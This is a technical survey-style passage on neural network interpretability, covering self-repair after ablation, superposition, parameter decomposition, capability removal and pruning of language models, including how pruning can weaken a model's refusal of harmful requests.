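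Gong and colleagues report that removing all three name movers lowers this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, which earlier researchers had labelled backups, raise their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held those eight heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. Their ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.67 for the best score computed on the intact model. The ranking did much worse in a broader test of twelve cases involving four kinds of mechanism, where its average rank correlation with measured repair was only 0.12.

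McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a larger model with seven billion weights. They gave it factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. The layer's direct effect is what it adds itself to the logit of the predicted word. Its total effect is how much ablating it changes that logit once everything after it has responded. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also break later layers.

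After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect after the monster that grows new heads. Some late layers of neurons that had been lowering the predicted word's logit also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle of the network, the two responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. One earlier hypothesis was that models learn to compensate from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off components. This model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

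Such recovery is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for it in individual heads on ordinary training text, in several model families. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was partial on average and very noisy. For a single head, it could be near zero on one word and larger than the head's direct contribution on another.

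Some of the compensation after a head is removed comes from rescaling rather than from other components. Before computing logits, a transformer divides its running total of activations by a measure of that total's size. Removing a head usually shrinks the total, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Suppose a word's logit is 10, a head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up what remains by 2 percent. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, and the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30 percent of a head's direct effect, though they treat the figure as only a rough indication.

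Rushing and Nanda also traced part of the repair to a few neurons that partly cancel a head's contribution. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, the net effect is 0.3x. Ablating the head removes both terms, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, and the 0.7x difference looks like repair. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons often made up for 10 percent or more of a head's direct effect. But the neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt, and Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

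### Changing a component by degrees

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that the later components were already opposing the ablated component, and that ablation merely removes what they were opposing. Deleting a component outright can't test this, because it gives only one measurement before and one after. Those two measurements can be the same whether a later component switches on only after the deletion or has been responding in proportion all along.

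In one study, four models with seven to nine billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The study identified one or two "core" neurons in each model. Giving these neurons the activations they have on the partner statement cut the model's margin for the correct verdict by 52.7 to 56.6 percent. This swap reverses the neurons' signal. If the response is roughly linear, only removing the signal would reduce the margin by about half as much.

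Next they varied the core's activation in steps. They measure each step as a dose, λ, which is +1 at the natural activation, −1 at the partner's activation and 0 halfway between:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

v is the value assigned to the neuron, m is the midpoint between its natural activation and its activation on the partner statement, and Δ is the partner activation minus the natural one. If a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, then setting it to 6 on the true statement is a dose of +1. Setting it to 4 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 2 is a dose of −1.

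At each dose they measured the contribution E of later neurons and of other fixed directions in the model's activations. They did this by giving a direction the value it takes on the partner statement, with the core dosed in the same way, and recording how far the margin for the correct verdict fell. A positive E means that the direction supports the correct verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. The results approximately followed a straight line:

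E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal either way, and γ is how strongly that contribution depends on the core. For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral, own is about −0.39 and γ is about −0.40, so the neuron contributes −0.79 in the intact model, −0.39 at a dose of 0 and roughly nothing at −1. Its opposition fades steadily as the core's signal weakens, without a threshold at which it switches on.

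Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call the 52 directions with a negative slope "counterweights" and the 16 with a positive slope "relays". They chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words like "true" and "false", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ in the rest of the model.

The figure of 68 concerns only whether there is a slope. To check whether the line is straight, they fitted each line at three doses and predicted the contribution at +½ and −½. The median error was 9 percent of a direction's range. A quadratic curve fitted these points considerably better, so the relationship is close to linear but not exactly linear. For most directions, the response levels off outside the range from −1 to +1, so the line no longer fits there. In the four larger models, all of these results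 come from one kind of question with a one-word answer.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten later heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier researchers had labelled five of these seven as backups.

However, a pure backup can also have a negative slope, so a negative slope doesn't show that a component opposes anything. In the earlier example, min(1, a + b), suppose a is lowered gradually from 1 to 0. Removing b then lowers the output by 1 − a, which is a straight line in a. If a = 1 is a dose of +1 and a = 0 is a dose of −1, b has own = ½ and γ = −½, so it is classed as a counterweight even though it is purely a backup.

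The two cases differ in what the component contributes in the intact model. The four counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues feature, one per model, all opposed the correct verdict before any intervention, as their account requires. But they also list a neuron in layer 24 of Mistral with an own of 0.095 and a γ of −0.093. It contributes almost nothing in the intact model and more as the core's signal weakens, much like b. So their results are good evidence that compensation is often gradual and comes from connections that are active before the ablation, but weaker evidence that it is always a release of opposition. Ahmad and colleagues also don't rule out components that switch on only after an ablation.

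Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the repair came from heads known to suppress the answer. They ablated ten heads that retrieve the correct name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, and found 0.97 logits of repair. The suppressing heads accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing less. These heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits before the ablation, so they could not have accounted for all the repair even if they had stopped suppressing entirely. Other heads and layers of neurons supplied 0.51, and the rest came from rescaling.

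The amount of repair also depended on model size. Gupta and colleagues removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each of six Pythia models trained on the same data. In the smallest model, with 410 million weights, the rest of the network made up the entire loss. In the largest, with 12 billion, 0.38 of the 0.5 logits stayed lost. The largest model still had backups. In a similar experiment, holding them at their original outputs increased the damage by about 0.30 logits. On this task at least, ablating one group of heads would understate its importance much more in a small model than in a large one.

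### How this misleads a ranking

One error is to underestimate the importance of a component that has a backup. Removing the three name movers reduces the margin by only 11 percent, so a ranking by ablation effect could place them below heads that contribute less but have no backup. Rushing and Nanda are not very concerned about this when the aim is only to find the important components, because a few components usually matter far more than the others and stay near the top even if repair hides part of their effect. The error matters more when the aim is to remove a behaviour, because a mask that includes the name movers but not their backups will leave most of the behaviour in place.

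A component that offsets others is also easy to mistake for a useless one. In the intact Gemma model, a neuron in layer 38 works against the correct verdict, so someone pruning the model to keep its accuracy might reasonably delete it. But when Ahmad and colleagues reversed the core's signal, the model still tended to answer correctly, and overriding this neuron then removed 31 percent of the remaining margin on true statements. Scores that drop the sign can lead a reader of the mask to make the opposite mistake and take such a neuron for a source of the verdict.

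A third error is to assume that the value used for an ablation is neutral. In the earlier example of the core neuron with activations of 6 and 2, setting the neuron to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which more than reverses its signal and damages the verdict. On the false statement, zero is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal that the statement is false and strengthens the verdict.

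Other common choices also have problems. Replacing an activation with its average over many statements gives a dose near 0 on average, but the dose can be large for pairs whose two activations are close together. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Copying the activation from a randomly chosen statement changes little if that statement has the same verdict, and roughly reverses the signal if it doesn't. Zeroing can also shrink the running total so much that the rescaling outweighs the loss. Rushing and Nanda saw this in one head, where zeroing sometimes raised the correct word's logit even though the head had been supporting that word. When matched pairs of examples are available, ablating at both the midpoint and the partner's value takes only one more run per example than a single ablation, and shows how much the result depends on the choice of replacement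 value.

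## Features that share the same weights

An important neuron can look useless if a backup takes over when it is removed. Superposition is a problem even when every neuron's score is exactly right, because the behaviour someone wants to remove may not correspond to any neuron or group of neurons.

A feature is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a photograph. The network represents it as a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activations across the neurons. In superposition, there are more of these directions than neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of features through a narrow layer and then recover the list. With two neurons and five features that were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network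 stored four of them, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent it stored all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Representing more features than there are neurons causes interference. Two neurons have room for only two perpendicular directions, so with more features some directions overlap, and when one feature is present, the activations also partly match those of other features. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere. A subsequent ReLU also helps by setting negative interference to zero, and networks without a ReLU never used superposition in these experiments.

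Elhage and colleagues define superposition using a matrix W whose columns are the feature directions. The representation is in superposition if WᵀW, the matrix of dot products between every pair of directions, has no inverse. This is always true when there are more features than neurons.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose two neurons represent three features, A, B and C, with directions of length 1 at 45, 165 and 285 degrees, where neuron 1 is the horizontal axis and neuron 2 the vertical one. Even spacing is best when the three features are equally important and equally rare. The activations are (0.71, 0.71) when only A is present, (−0.97, 0.26) when only B is, and (0.26, −0.97) when only C is.

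A later layer reads a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching entry in that feature's direction and adding the products. When only A is present, its readout is 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 1. The readouts for B and C are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into 0, so the network recovers the list perfectly. If A and B are both present, each of their readouts is only 0.5.

Suppose we want to remove A. Multiplying each neuron's activation by its gradient gives both neurons a score of 0.5 for A, and zeroing either one lowers A's readout by exactly that amount. The table shows each feature's readout when only that feature is present.

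| Intervention | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Zero neuron 1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Zero neuron 2 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Remove A's direction from the activations | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Delete the weights that write A | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Zeroing neuron 1 leaves half of A and destroys nearly all of B. Zeroing both neurons removes A and everything else. Subtracting the scores for other features, as Hatefi and colleagues did for toxic text, would show that neuron 1 matters more for B and neuron 2 more for C, which rules out removing either neuron. This fails even though the scores are exact, because neurons are the wrong unit to score when A shares them with B and C.

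Removing A's direction means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it. This eliminates A, but B and C each lose a quarter of their readout, because in general a feature loses a fraction equal to the square of its overlap with the removed direction, and here the overlap is −0.5. Later weights could make up for this loss by scaling the readouts up by a third. However, B and C now point in exactly opposite directions, so when both are present they cancel and each reads 0 instead of the previous 0.5, which rescaling can't fix.

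The result in the last row of the table appears to have no downside because each feature in this small network has its own input, so the two weights that carry A into the layer carry nothing else. In a larger network, the inputs to a layer are usually mixtures of features. Each weight then carries a bit of many features, and the part of the weight matrix that writes A is spread over most of its entries.

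### Scoring directions

The scores described earlier need little change to work for directions. For a direction u of length 1, activation times gradient becomes (h·u)(g·u), where h is the list of activations and g is the gradient with respect to them. In the example, the score for A's direction is 1, which is exactly what A loses when we remove that direction.

Knowing which directions to score is harder. With labelled examples, a researcher can average the activations with the feature and subtract the average without it, but the result also includes anything else that differs between the two groups. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second network that learns to express each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. But the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, and larger dictionaries tend to split features into finer ones, so two autoencoders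 can give different sets of features.

Removing a few directions can be fairly selective in practice. *SCALPEL* (2026) removes abilities from a one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2 by training low-rank edits, which change a weight matrix along only a few directions. Removing translation lowered translation accuracy from 82.5 to 57.5 percent and left perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, at about 11. Removing "language generation" lowered accuracy on that ability from 100 to 77.8 percent but raised perplexity to 51. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) looks for a small set of directions behind a hazardous capability and adjusts the edit to spare directions that useful abilities depend on. It reports that the capability's effects were concentrated in relatively few directions, and that removing them interfered little with other hazardous capabilities.

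Neither result settles whether finding the right directions made the difference, and a test with sparse-autoencoder features gives reason for caution. In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) used PISCES, which edits weights along chosen autoencoder features, to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and the Republic of Ireland from a model with two billion weights. They then tried to restore the knowledge with further training. The PISCES edits resisted this better than an untargeted method did, but so did several models given the same edit on randomly chosen features, although the random edits had removed less in the first place. The resistance may therefore come from the editing operation rather than the choice of features. Proud and Fram call the comparison inconclusive because the random controls were incomplete and did not all do the same amount of damage.

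*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) measures selectivity against a random control. It divides the change in the target features by the change in all the others, then divides that ratio by the same ratio for an equal number of randomly chosen components. A value of 1 means the selected components did no better than random ones.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition aims for the last row of the table, in networks where nobody can read the answer off the inputs. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed writing a network's weights as a sum of components that meet three conditions:

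1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
3. Each component is as simple as possible, spanning few layers and few directions.

Ideally, the triangle's weight matrix would be split into three components, each containing the weights that write one feature. Standard matrix factorizations can't do this because they split a matrix with two rows into at most two components.

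Attribution-based parameter decomposition uses gradients to estimate how much each component of the weights matters for an input. It runs the network with only the top few components and adjusts them until the output matches the original. In tests on a network that stores five features in two neurons and another that stores forty in ten, the components matched the true directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match, but were about 7 to 11 percent too small. The method also largely separated 100 simple functions that a network computed with 50 neurons, although some components partly served a second function.

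This method still relies on a gradient score, which has the weaknesses described earlier, and the user must guess how many components an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces both with a trained function that predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. During training, it multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same, while a penalty pushes every g towards 0. A component can therefore have g = 0 only if removing any part of it, in any combination with the other unimportant components, leaves the output unchanged. The resulting components matched the true directions to three decimal places, and their sizes were within about 3 percent of the true values.

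The two methods disagreed about part of the network with 100 functions. In the matrix that carries the neurons' output onward, the attribution-based method found roughly one component per function, while the stochastic method found a single block that can't be divided. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey believe the block is correct and attribute the other result to a badly chosen setting, though they say they were originally unsure what the right answer was. Both papers tested their methods only on toy models, and even there the "ground truth" can be partly inferred, as this case shows.

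Redundancy is a problem here too. In the earlier min(1, *a* + *b*) example, the decomposition can assign an importance of 1 to *a* and 0 to *b*, and every condition holds because *a* is enough by itself. But deleting *a* won't remove the behaviour, because *b* is still there.

### From toy networks to language models

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the stochastic version to small transformers. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) produced the first decomposition of a full language model, a tiny one with four layers and 67 million weights. Their method, VPD, adds a search for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant components, instead of relying on random ones. It left 9,972 components in use, and the model needed about 205 of them on average at each position in a text.

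The decomposition is only approximate. With only the components that VPD marks as having any importance, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training compute. Some combinations of the "unimportant" components are also harmful. A 20-step search for a damaging combination produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original model's predictions (0 means identical), and a 160-step search produced 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a faithful decomposition need not withstand every such search, but it's unclear how much failure is acceptable.

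Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a component that was active almost only on the first character of emoticons. They changed its output to make the model turn every emoticon into the surprised face ":o", which worked, with some side effects. For comparison, they trained a LoRA, a small set of extra weights, to do the same job. With 947 training examples, the LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit, both near emoticons and in text generally. With 10 examples, it had fewer only near emoticons. They say they cherry-picked the task because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to it.

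Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute, so Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only what a model uses on chosen inputs and leave the rest in one catch-all component. They applied this to a 12-layer model that completes the Python line "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Of the 248 components they found, some mattered for only one of the two lines. Deleting the components specific to one line erased its completion and barely changed predictions on other text (divergence below 0.01). Swapping what two pairs of components write made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". The training procedure had not optimized for swaps, so the swap is better evidence than deletion that the components do what the decomposition implies.

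This result required fitting the decomposition to ordinary text as well as the two lines. When Vigouroux and Sharkey fitted one to the two lines alone, it reproduced the model's answers, but deleting any of its components did heavy damage elsewhere. So a set of components can explain a behaviour well on the examples and still be useless for removing it.

Proud and Fram describe the two completions as an easy target, and their attempts on factual knowledge went worse. They used VPD on the 67-million-weight model and added a reward for components whose removal suppresses one fact and spares the rest. None of six settings worked, even on the 34 facts used for fitting. Weak edits left the fact in place, strong ones damaged neighbouring facts or general text, and sometimes the method selected the same component for different facts. They also tried the targeted method on facts about film directors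 in a model with 1.7 billion weights. It was more specific than deleting random pieces, clearly in one run and slightly in another, but accuracy fell only from 0.90 to between 0.66 and 0.70 before the edits began to damage other film facts. An untargeted method lowered accuracy by about 0.70, but the two methods are hard to compare because Proud and Fram did not check the untargeted method's side effects at that depth.

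### Superposition or ordinary sharing

Superposition is one of at least three arrangements that can make two behaviours depend on the same weights, or make removing one harm the other. Researchers often see either result and conclude that the network is using superposition. The cause matters because scoring a better unit may help with superposition but can't separate two abilities that use the same computation.

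A network can mix features across neurons without superposition. Suppose two neurons represent two features, at 45 and 135 degrees. These directions are perpendicular, so removing one leaves a readout of 0 for that feature and 1 for the other. Zeroing neuron 1 instead halves both readouts, which can make the features look entangled. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about larger codes, in which every neuron can take part in every feature even when there are no more features than dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) also notes that features have to overlap only once a network represents more of them than it has dimensions. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are therefore weak evidence of superposition.

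Two abilities can also share a feature. Translating a sentence and summarizing it both require grammar, and no choice of directions will remove grammar from one and leave it in the other. A shared feature seems the more natural explanation for the jump in perplexity when *SCALPEL* removed language generation, since predicting text is much the same ability. The overlap between weights for harmful and ordinary answers, which Orgad and colleagues excluded from their mask, could come from a shared feature or from separate features that use the same weights.

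The most direct evidence for superposition would be a count showing more features than dimensions. Researchers can make this count in toy models because they chose the features themselves. Nobody has a list of features for a language model, and Elhage and colleagues name a statistical test for superposition as an open question. Without a direct measurement, their case for real networks is that the toy models predict patterns seen there, such as layers where some neurons respond to one thing and others to several. The best example is the image classifier InceptionV1, whose later layers contain more neurons that respond to several things. Later layers probably detect rarer things, and rarity drives superposition in the toy models.

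*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tries to measure superposition with sparse autoencoders, and notes that an earlier weight-based measure wasn't meant for general use. The resulting feature count is only as trustworthy as the assumption that the autoencoder's dictionary contains the network's real features.

The pattern of damage might be more informative. When there was room, the toy networks gave perpendicular directions to features that occur together and opposite directions to features that never do. If larger networks do this too, removing a feature should often harm something unrelated, while removing a shared computation should harm related abilities. A retain set containing only examples similar to the forget set could then miss the damage from superposition.

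The damage that Proud and Fram saw mostly affected related abilities. In three of five runs, for example, an attempt to remove Perl damaged Bash, another programming language, before it had removed enough Perl. That looks more like sharing. However, they measured mostly related abilities, and toy networks that are short of capacity put features that occur together side by side, which would also produce this pattern.

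Vigouroux and Sharkey used decomposition to extract 1,638 components that the four-layer model uses on CSS, the language for styling web pages. Many of these were also active on other text, so deleting all of them was not an option. If the decomposition had already separated any features that merely overlapped, the remaining overlap reflects real sharing between CSS and other text, but it may not have done so. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one participant thought VPD should in theory be able to separate two circuits that are both active on much of the data, but didn't know whether it could do so yet in practice. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by controlling, during training, which weights an ability may use.

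## Pruning to shrink a model

Backup components and shared weights make it hard to remove one behaviour, but they cause much less trouble when the aim is only to shrink a model. If two components do the same job, a pruner can delete either one. The scores only have to be right at the low end of the ranking, where even a crude score usually finds enough dispensable weights. Many methods also retrain the network after pruning, so the remaining weights can compensate for mistaken deletions.

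### Deleting and retraining

Han, Pool and colleagues (2015), in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, shrank image classifiers using the simplest importance score, a weight's magnitude. They trained each network, deleted every weight whose magnitude fell below a threshold, retrained the rest, and repeated the pruning and retraining. This cut AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy.

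Much of this pruning depended on retraining. Without it, only about half of AlexNet's weights could be deleted before accuracy fell. Retraining AlexNet took 173 hours, compared with 75 for the original training. Deleting weights in several rounds also helped, since a single round of pruning and retraining shrank AlexNet only fivefold without losing accuracy. As in the two-weight network earlier, deleting one weight can make another more important. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, notes that magnitude pruning can remove such weights too early.

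Retraining can also hide large differences between scores. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), another survey, describes a method based on second derivatives that left VGG and AlexNet with under 5 percent error before retraining, compared with over 73 percent for magnitude pruning. After retraining, the two methods achieved similar compression. The better score mainly shortened retraining, so accuracy after retraining is a poor measure of how well a score ranks weights.

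Weight magnitudes in a trained network contain some information about which inputs the network uses. Han and colleagues trained a small network to read digits and pruned its smallest weights. Most of the weights left in the first layer were connected to pixels near the centre of the image, where the digits are.

### Pruning language models without retraining

Retraining a model with 175 billion weights takes an enormous amount of compute, so researchers looked for ways to prune language models in one pass. Choosing weights by magnitude worked badly. When Frantar and Alistarh (2023) deleted half of the weights in OPT-175B this way, its perplexity rose from 8.35 to about 43,000. When they used their own method, *SparseGPT*, to delete half, perplexity was 8.21, slightly better than the original, though they think the improvement is specific to the dataset.

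SparseGPT works through each layer's weight matrix column by column. Whenever it deletes a weight, it adjusts the weights in later columns to compensate. It chooses what to delete in blocks of 128 columns, so later choices take earlier adjustments into account.

Wanda makes no adjustments but does almost as well. The table shows Sun and colleagues' results for LLaMA-7B with half its weights deleted. The intact model has a perplexity of 5.68.

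| Score | Which weights it compares with each other | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | All weights in a layer | 17.29 |
| Magnitude | Weights from the same input | 8.86 |
| Wanda | All weights in a layer | 7.95 |
| Wanda | Weights into the same neuron | 7.26 |
| SparseGPT, with adjustments | Weights in a block of 128 columns | 7.22 |

Both versions of magnitude pruning delete the smallest weights from each input first, but the version in the second row removes exactly half of every input's weights. This change alone closes most of the gap between magnitude pruning and Wanda. Magnitude pruning therefore failed on this model mostly because it took too many weights from some inputs and too few from others, and much less because it chose the wrong weights within an input.

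Larger models tolerate pruning better. LLaMA-65B averaged 67.0 percent on seven tasks when intact, 66.7 percent after Wanda deleted half of its weights, and 62.7 percent after magnitude pruning deleted half. Deleting 70 percent of LLaMA-7B's weights with Wanda, however, raised its perplexity to 84.5. Fine-tuning helps here too. Three days of it on four GPUs lowered the perplexity of the half-pruned LLaMA-7B from 7.26 to 5.98.

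More recent papers such as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) and *Bielik-Minitron-7B* (2026) still describe Wanda as competitive with SparseGPT. However, Song, Bai and Zhao (2025) explain in *StructPrune* that scattered zeros do little to speed up ordinary hardware. Much current work therefore removes whole neurons, attention heads or layers. *Bielik-Minitron-7B* combines this kind of pruning with distillation, which trains the smaller model to imitate a larger one.

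Removing large pieces of a model is a much harder test of an importance score than removing individual weights. *PIP* (2025), a method that removes whole layers, raised the perplexity of OPT-1.3B from 16.9 to 20.4 at 12.5 percent compression and to 98.9 at 29.2 percent. When Frantar and Alistarh deleted half of the individual weights in a model of the same size and family, its perplexity rose only from 14.6 to 17.5.

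### Shuffling the mask

Some methods prune a network before training, while its weights are still random. Lee and colleagues used their first-order score, SNIP, this way, and the resulting networks train better than randomly pruned ones. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) reports that SNIP could remove 89 percent of the weights in the image classifier ResNet-18 without losing accuracy, while random pruning could remove only 20 percent.

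They then tested whether it mattered which individual weights SNIP chose. They shuffled the mask within each layer, keeping the number of weights the same but randomizing their positions, and trained the network as before. Accuracy stayed the same or improved, both for SNIP and for three other scores, including magnitude. The scores were useful only for determining how many weights each layer should keep.

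Magnitude pruning before training is the clearest example of this. The weights in each layer start as random draws, and standard initialization gives some layers a wider spread than others. Pruning the smallest weights across the whole network therefore removes more from the layers with a narrow spread, but the choice of weights within a layer is arbitrary. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning. Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, likewise found that shuffling barely changes the distribution of the surviving weights.

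Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, independently got the same result. They also computed the scores on images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real images, and this did no harm either. So they replaced the scores with a simple rule for how much each layer keeps. For ResNets, the share kept in layer l of L is proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), except that the last, fully connected layer always keeps 30 percent. For four layers, the formula gives relative shares of 20, 12, 6 and 2, so earlier layers keep a much larger share than later ones, apart from the last layer.

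When weights were chosen at random in proportions like these, a VGG network with 95 percent of its weights deleted classified 93.4 percent of small images correctly. SNIP had the same accuracy, and the full network reached 93.7 percent. At 98 percent deletion, random choice reached 92.5 percent and SNIP averaged 81.4 percent, partly because SNIP can leave some layers with very few weights.

In trained networks, however, the choice of individual weights does matter. Frankle and colleagues found that shuffling a magnitude mask computed after training lowers accuracy, and that SNIP becomes more sensitive to shuffling when applied later in training.

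It is less clear how early in training the choice of which weights to keep starts to matter. Su and colleagues found that a mask computed after training loses its advantage over a shuffled one if the surviving weights are reset to their initial values. *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) attributes conflicting results on this question largely to differences in how researchers trained the networks. *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* (2025) reports that shuffling does lower accuracy for a newer method that searches for a good mask at or near the start of training.

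These experiments show that a random mask spread evenly over the whole network can perform worse than a score-based mask just because the score divides the deletions better between layers. To test whether the score finds the right weights, the random mask has to delete as many weights from each layer as the score-based mask does. The same applies to random masks in unlearning.

### Super weights

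Most single weights hardly matter, but a few are extreme exceptions. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight in Llama-7B to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent, and its perplexity rose from 5.67 to 1,211. When they kept that weight and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights, accuracy fell only to 69.2 percent.

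"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" uses the term "super weight" for a single weight whose removal severely damages a model, and reports at most six in each model examined. In Llama-7B, the super weight multiplies an input that is already large, producing an enormous activation that persists through all the later layers. Restoring this activation after deleting the weight recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the loss of the activation explains only part of the damage. The intact model completed "Summer is hot. Winter is" with "cold", which it gave a probability of 81 percent. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9 percent.

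Yu and colleagues find a super weight by running one prompt and looking for a layer where both the largest input and the largest output spike. The positions of the two spikes give the weight's column and row. Wanda should also give such a weight a high score, because its input is so large. Magnitude pruning would normally keep the weight too, since it is unusually large, though not the largest. A pruned model can therefore work well even if the score used to prune it cannot distinguish the one vital weight from thousands of ordinary large ones.

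In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the deletion in ten models. In five, they deleted weights at the coordinates from Yu and colleagues, and all five models broke down. OLMo-1B's perplexity, for example, rose from 13 to 47,951. In the other five, they deleted the two largest weights in the relevant type of layer, and this had no measurable effect.

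Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the effect does not apply to all language models. But five models were unaffected, and they chose weights by magnitude in those five models and no others, so the result mainly shows that magnitude is a poor way to find super weights, as they also point out. These models may have super weights elsewhere, and finding out would require looking for activation spikes.

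They also tried training only the important weights and freezing the rest. OLMo-1B scored 60.7 percent on a four-choice test before this training. Training the top 4,096 super weights lowered the score to 26.3 percent, about the same as guessing, while training 4,096 random positions in the same type of layer raised it to 64.2 percent.

This is a striking gap, but the random control is a single run, and it's unclear which weights they trained. They describe ranking weights by magnitude in the method, but using activation spikes in the limitations. Most of the 4,096 weights can't have been super weights in the original sense, because only 58 positions produced the largest spikes across 1,000 passages. They also used only one learning rate. Smaller steps might have avoided the collapse, because even a small change to a weight with a very large input can change the output a lot. Even so, the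 experiment suggests that retraining only the top-scoring weights is risky, because training them may damage the model as deleting them can.

A super weight is necessary for almost everything a model does, so it isn't specific to any behaviour, but it can be replaced. *Superweight surgery*, a small experiment described in a forum post, deleted one of OLMo-1B's two super weights and then trained an adjustment to the matrix row that had contained it. After 400 training steps, the adjustment had undone 93 percent of the increase in loss. The repair was spread over tens of entries rather than just restoring the old weight, and keeping only the 16 largest entries made the repair much worse. The intact model apparently had no adequate backup for this weight, but a little training created one.

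### What the calibration data leaves out

Wanda and SparseGPT compute their scores using a sample of text called calibration data. Suppose a weight of 0.5 has an input that is active only when somebody makes a dangerous request. If the sample has no such requests, the input's size is 0, so the weight's Wanda score is also 0 and the weight is among the first pruned. Adding a single request that activates the input at 10 raises the score to 5.

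Perplexity hardly depends on the choice of calibration data. Sun and colleagues got a perplexity of 7.66 for a pruned LLaMA-7B with one calibration passage and 7.26 with 128 passages. But a model can keep a good perplexity and still lose abilities that rarely come up in ordinary text. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) warns that pruning can have harmful side effects even when perplexity and accuracy look intact, and tries to correct one of them, a tendency to repeat itself.

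Refusing dangerous requests is one ability that pruning can damage in this way. In *Hierarchical Safety Realignment*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2025) used Wanda to delete half the weights in each of six models that take both images and text, computing the scores on harmless images and instructions. All six models then gave harmful answers more often. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rate rose from 1.9 to 14.5 percent, while its average score on two ordinary benchmarks fell only from 90.8 to 88.6. For Qwen2-VL, the rate rose from 6.8 to 22.2 percent, but its benchmark average also fell by almost 10 points, so general damage may account for part of the increase.

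The choice of score made a large difference to safety but very little to benchmark results. Qwen2.5-VL's rate of harmful answers was 6.4 percent with SNIP and 3.1 percent with SparseGPT. SparseGPT was the safest of the three scores but had the lowest benchmark average, 87.3, so someone choosing by benchmarks alone would have rejected it.

Li and colleagues then tried to repair the models by restoring a few of the deleted weights:

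1. They ablated attention heads one at a time to find those with the greatest effect on how the model handles harmful requests.
2. Within those heads, they scored the weights again, this time on harmful requests paired with refusals.
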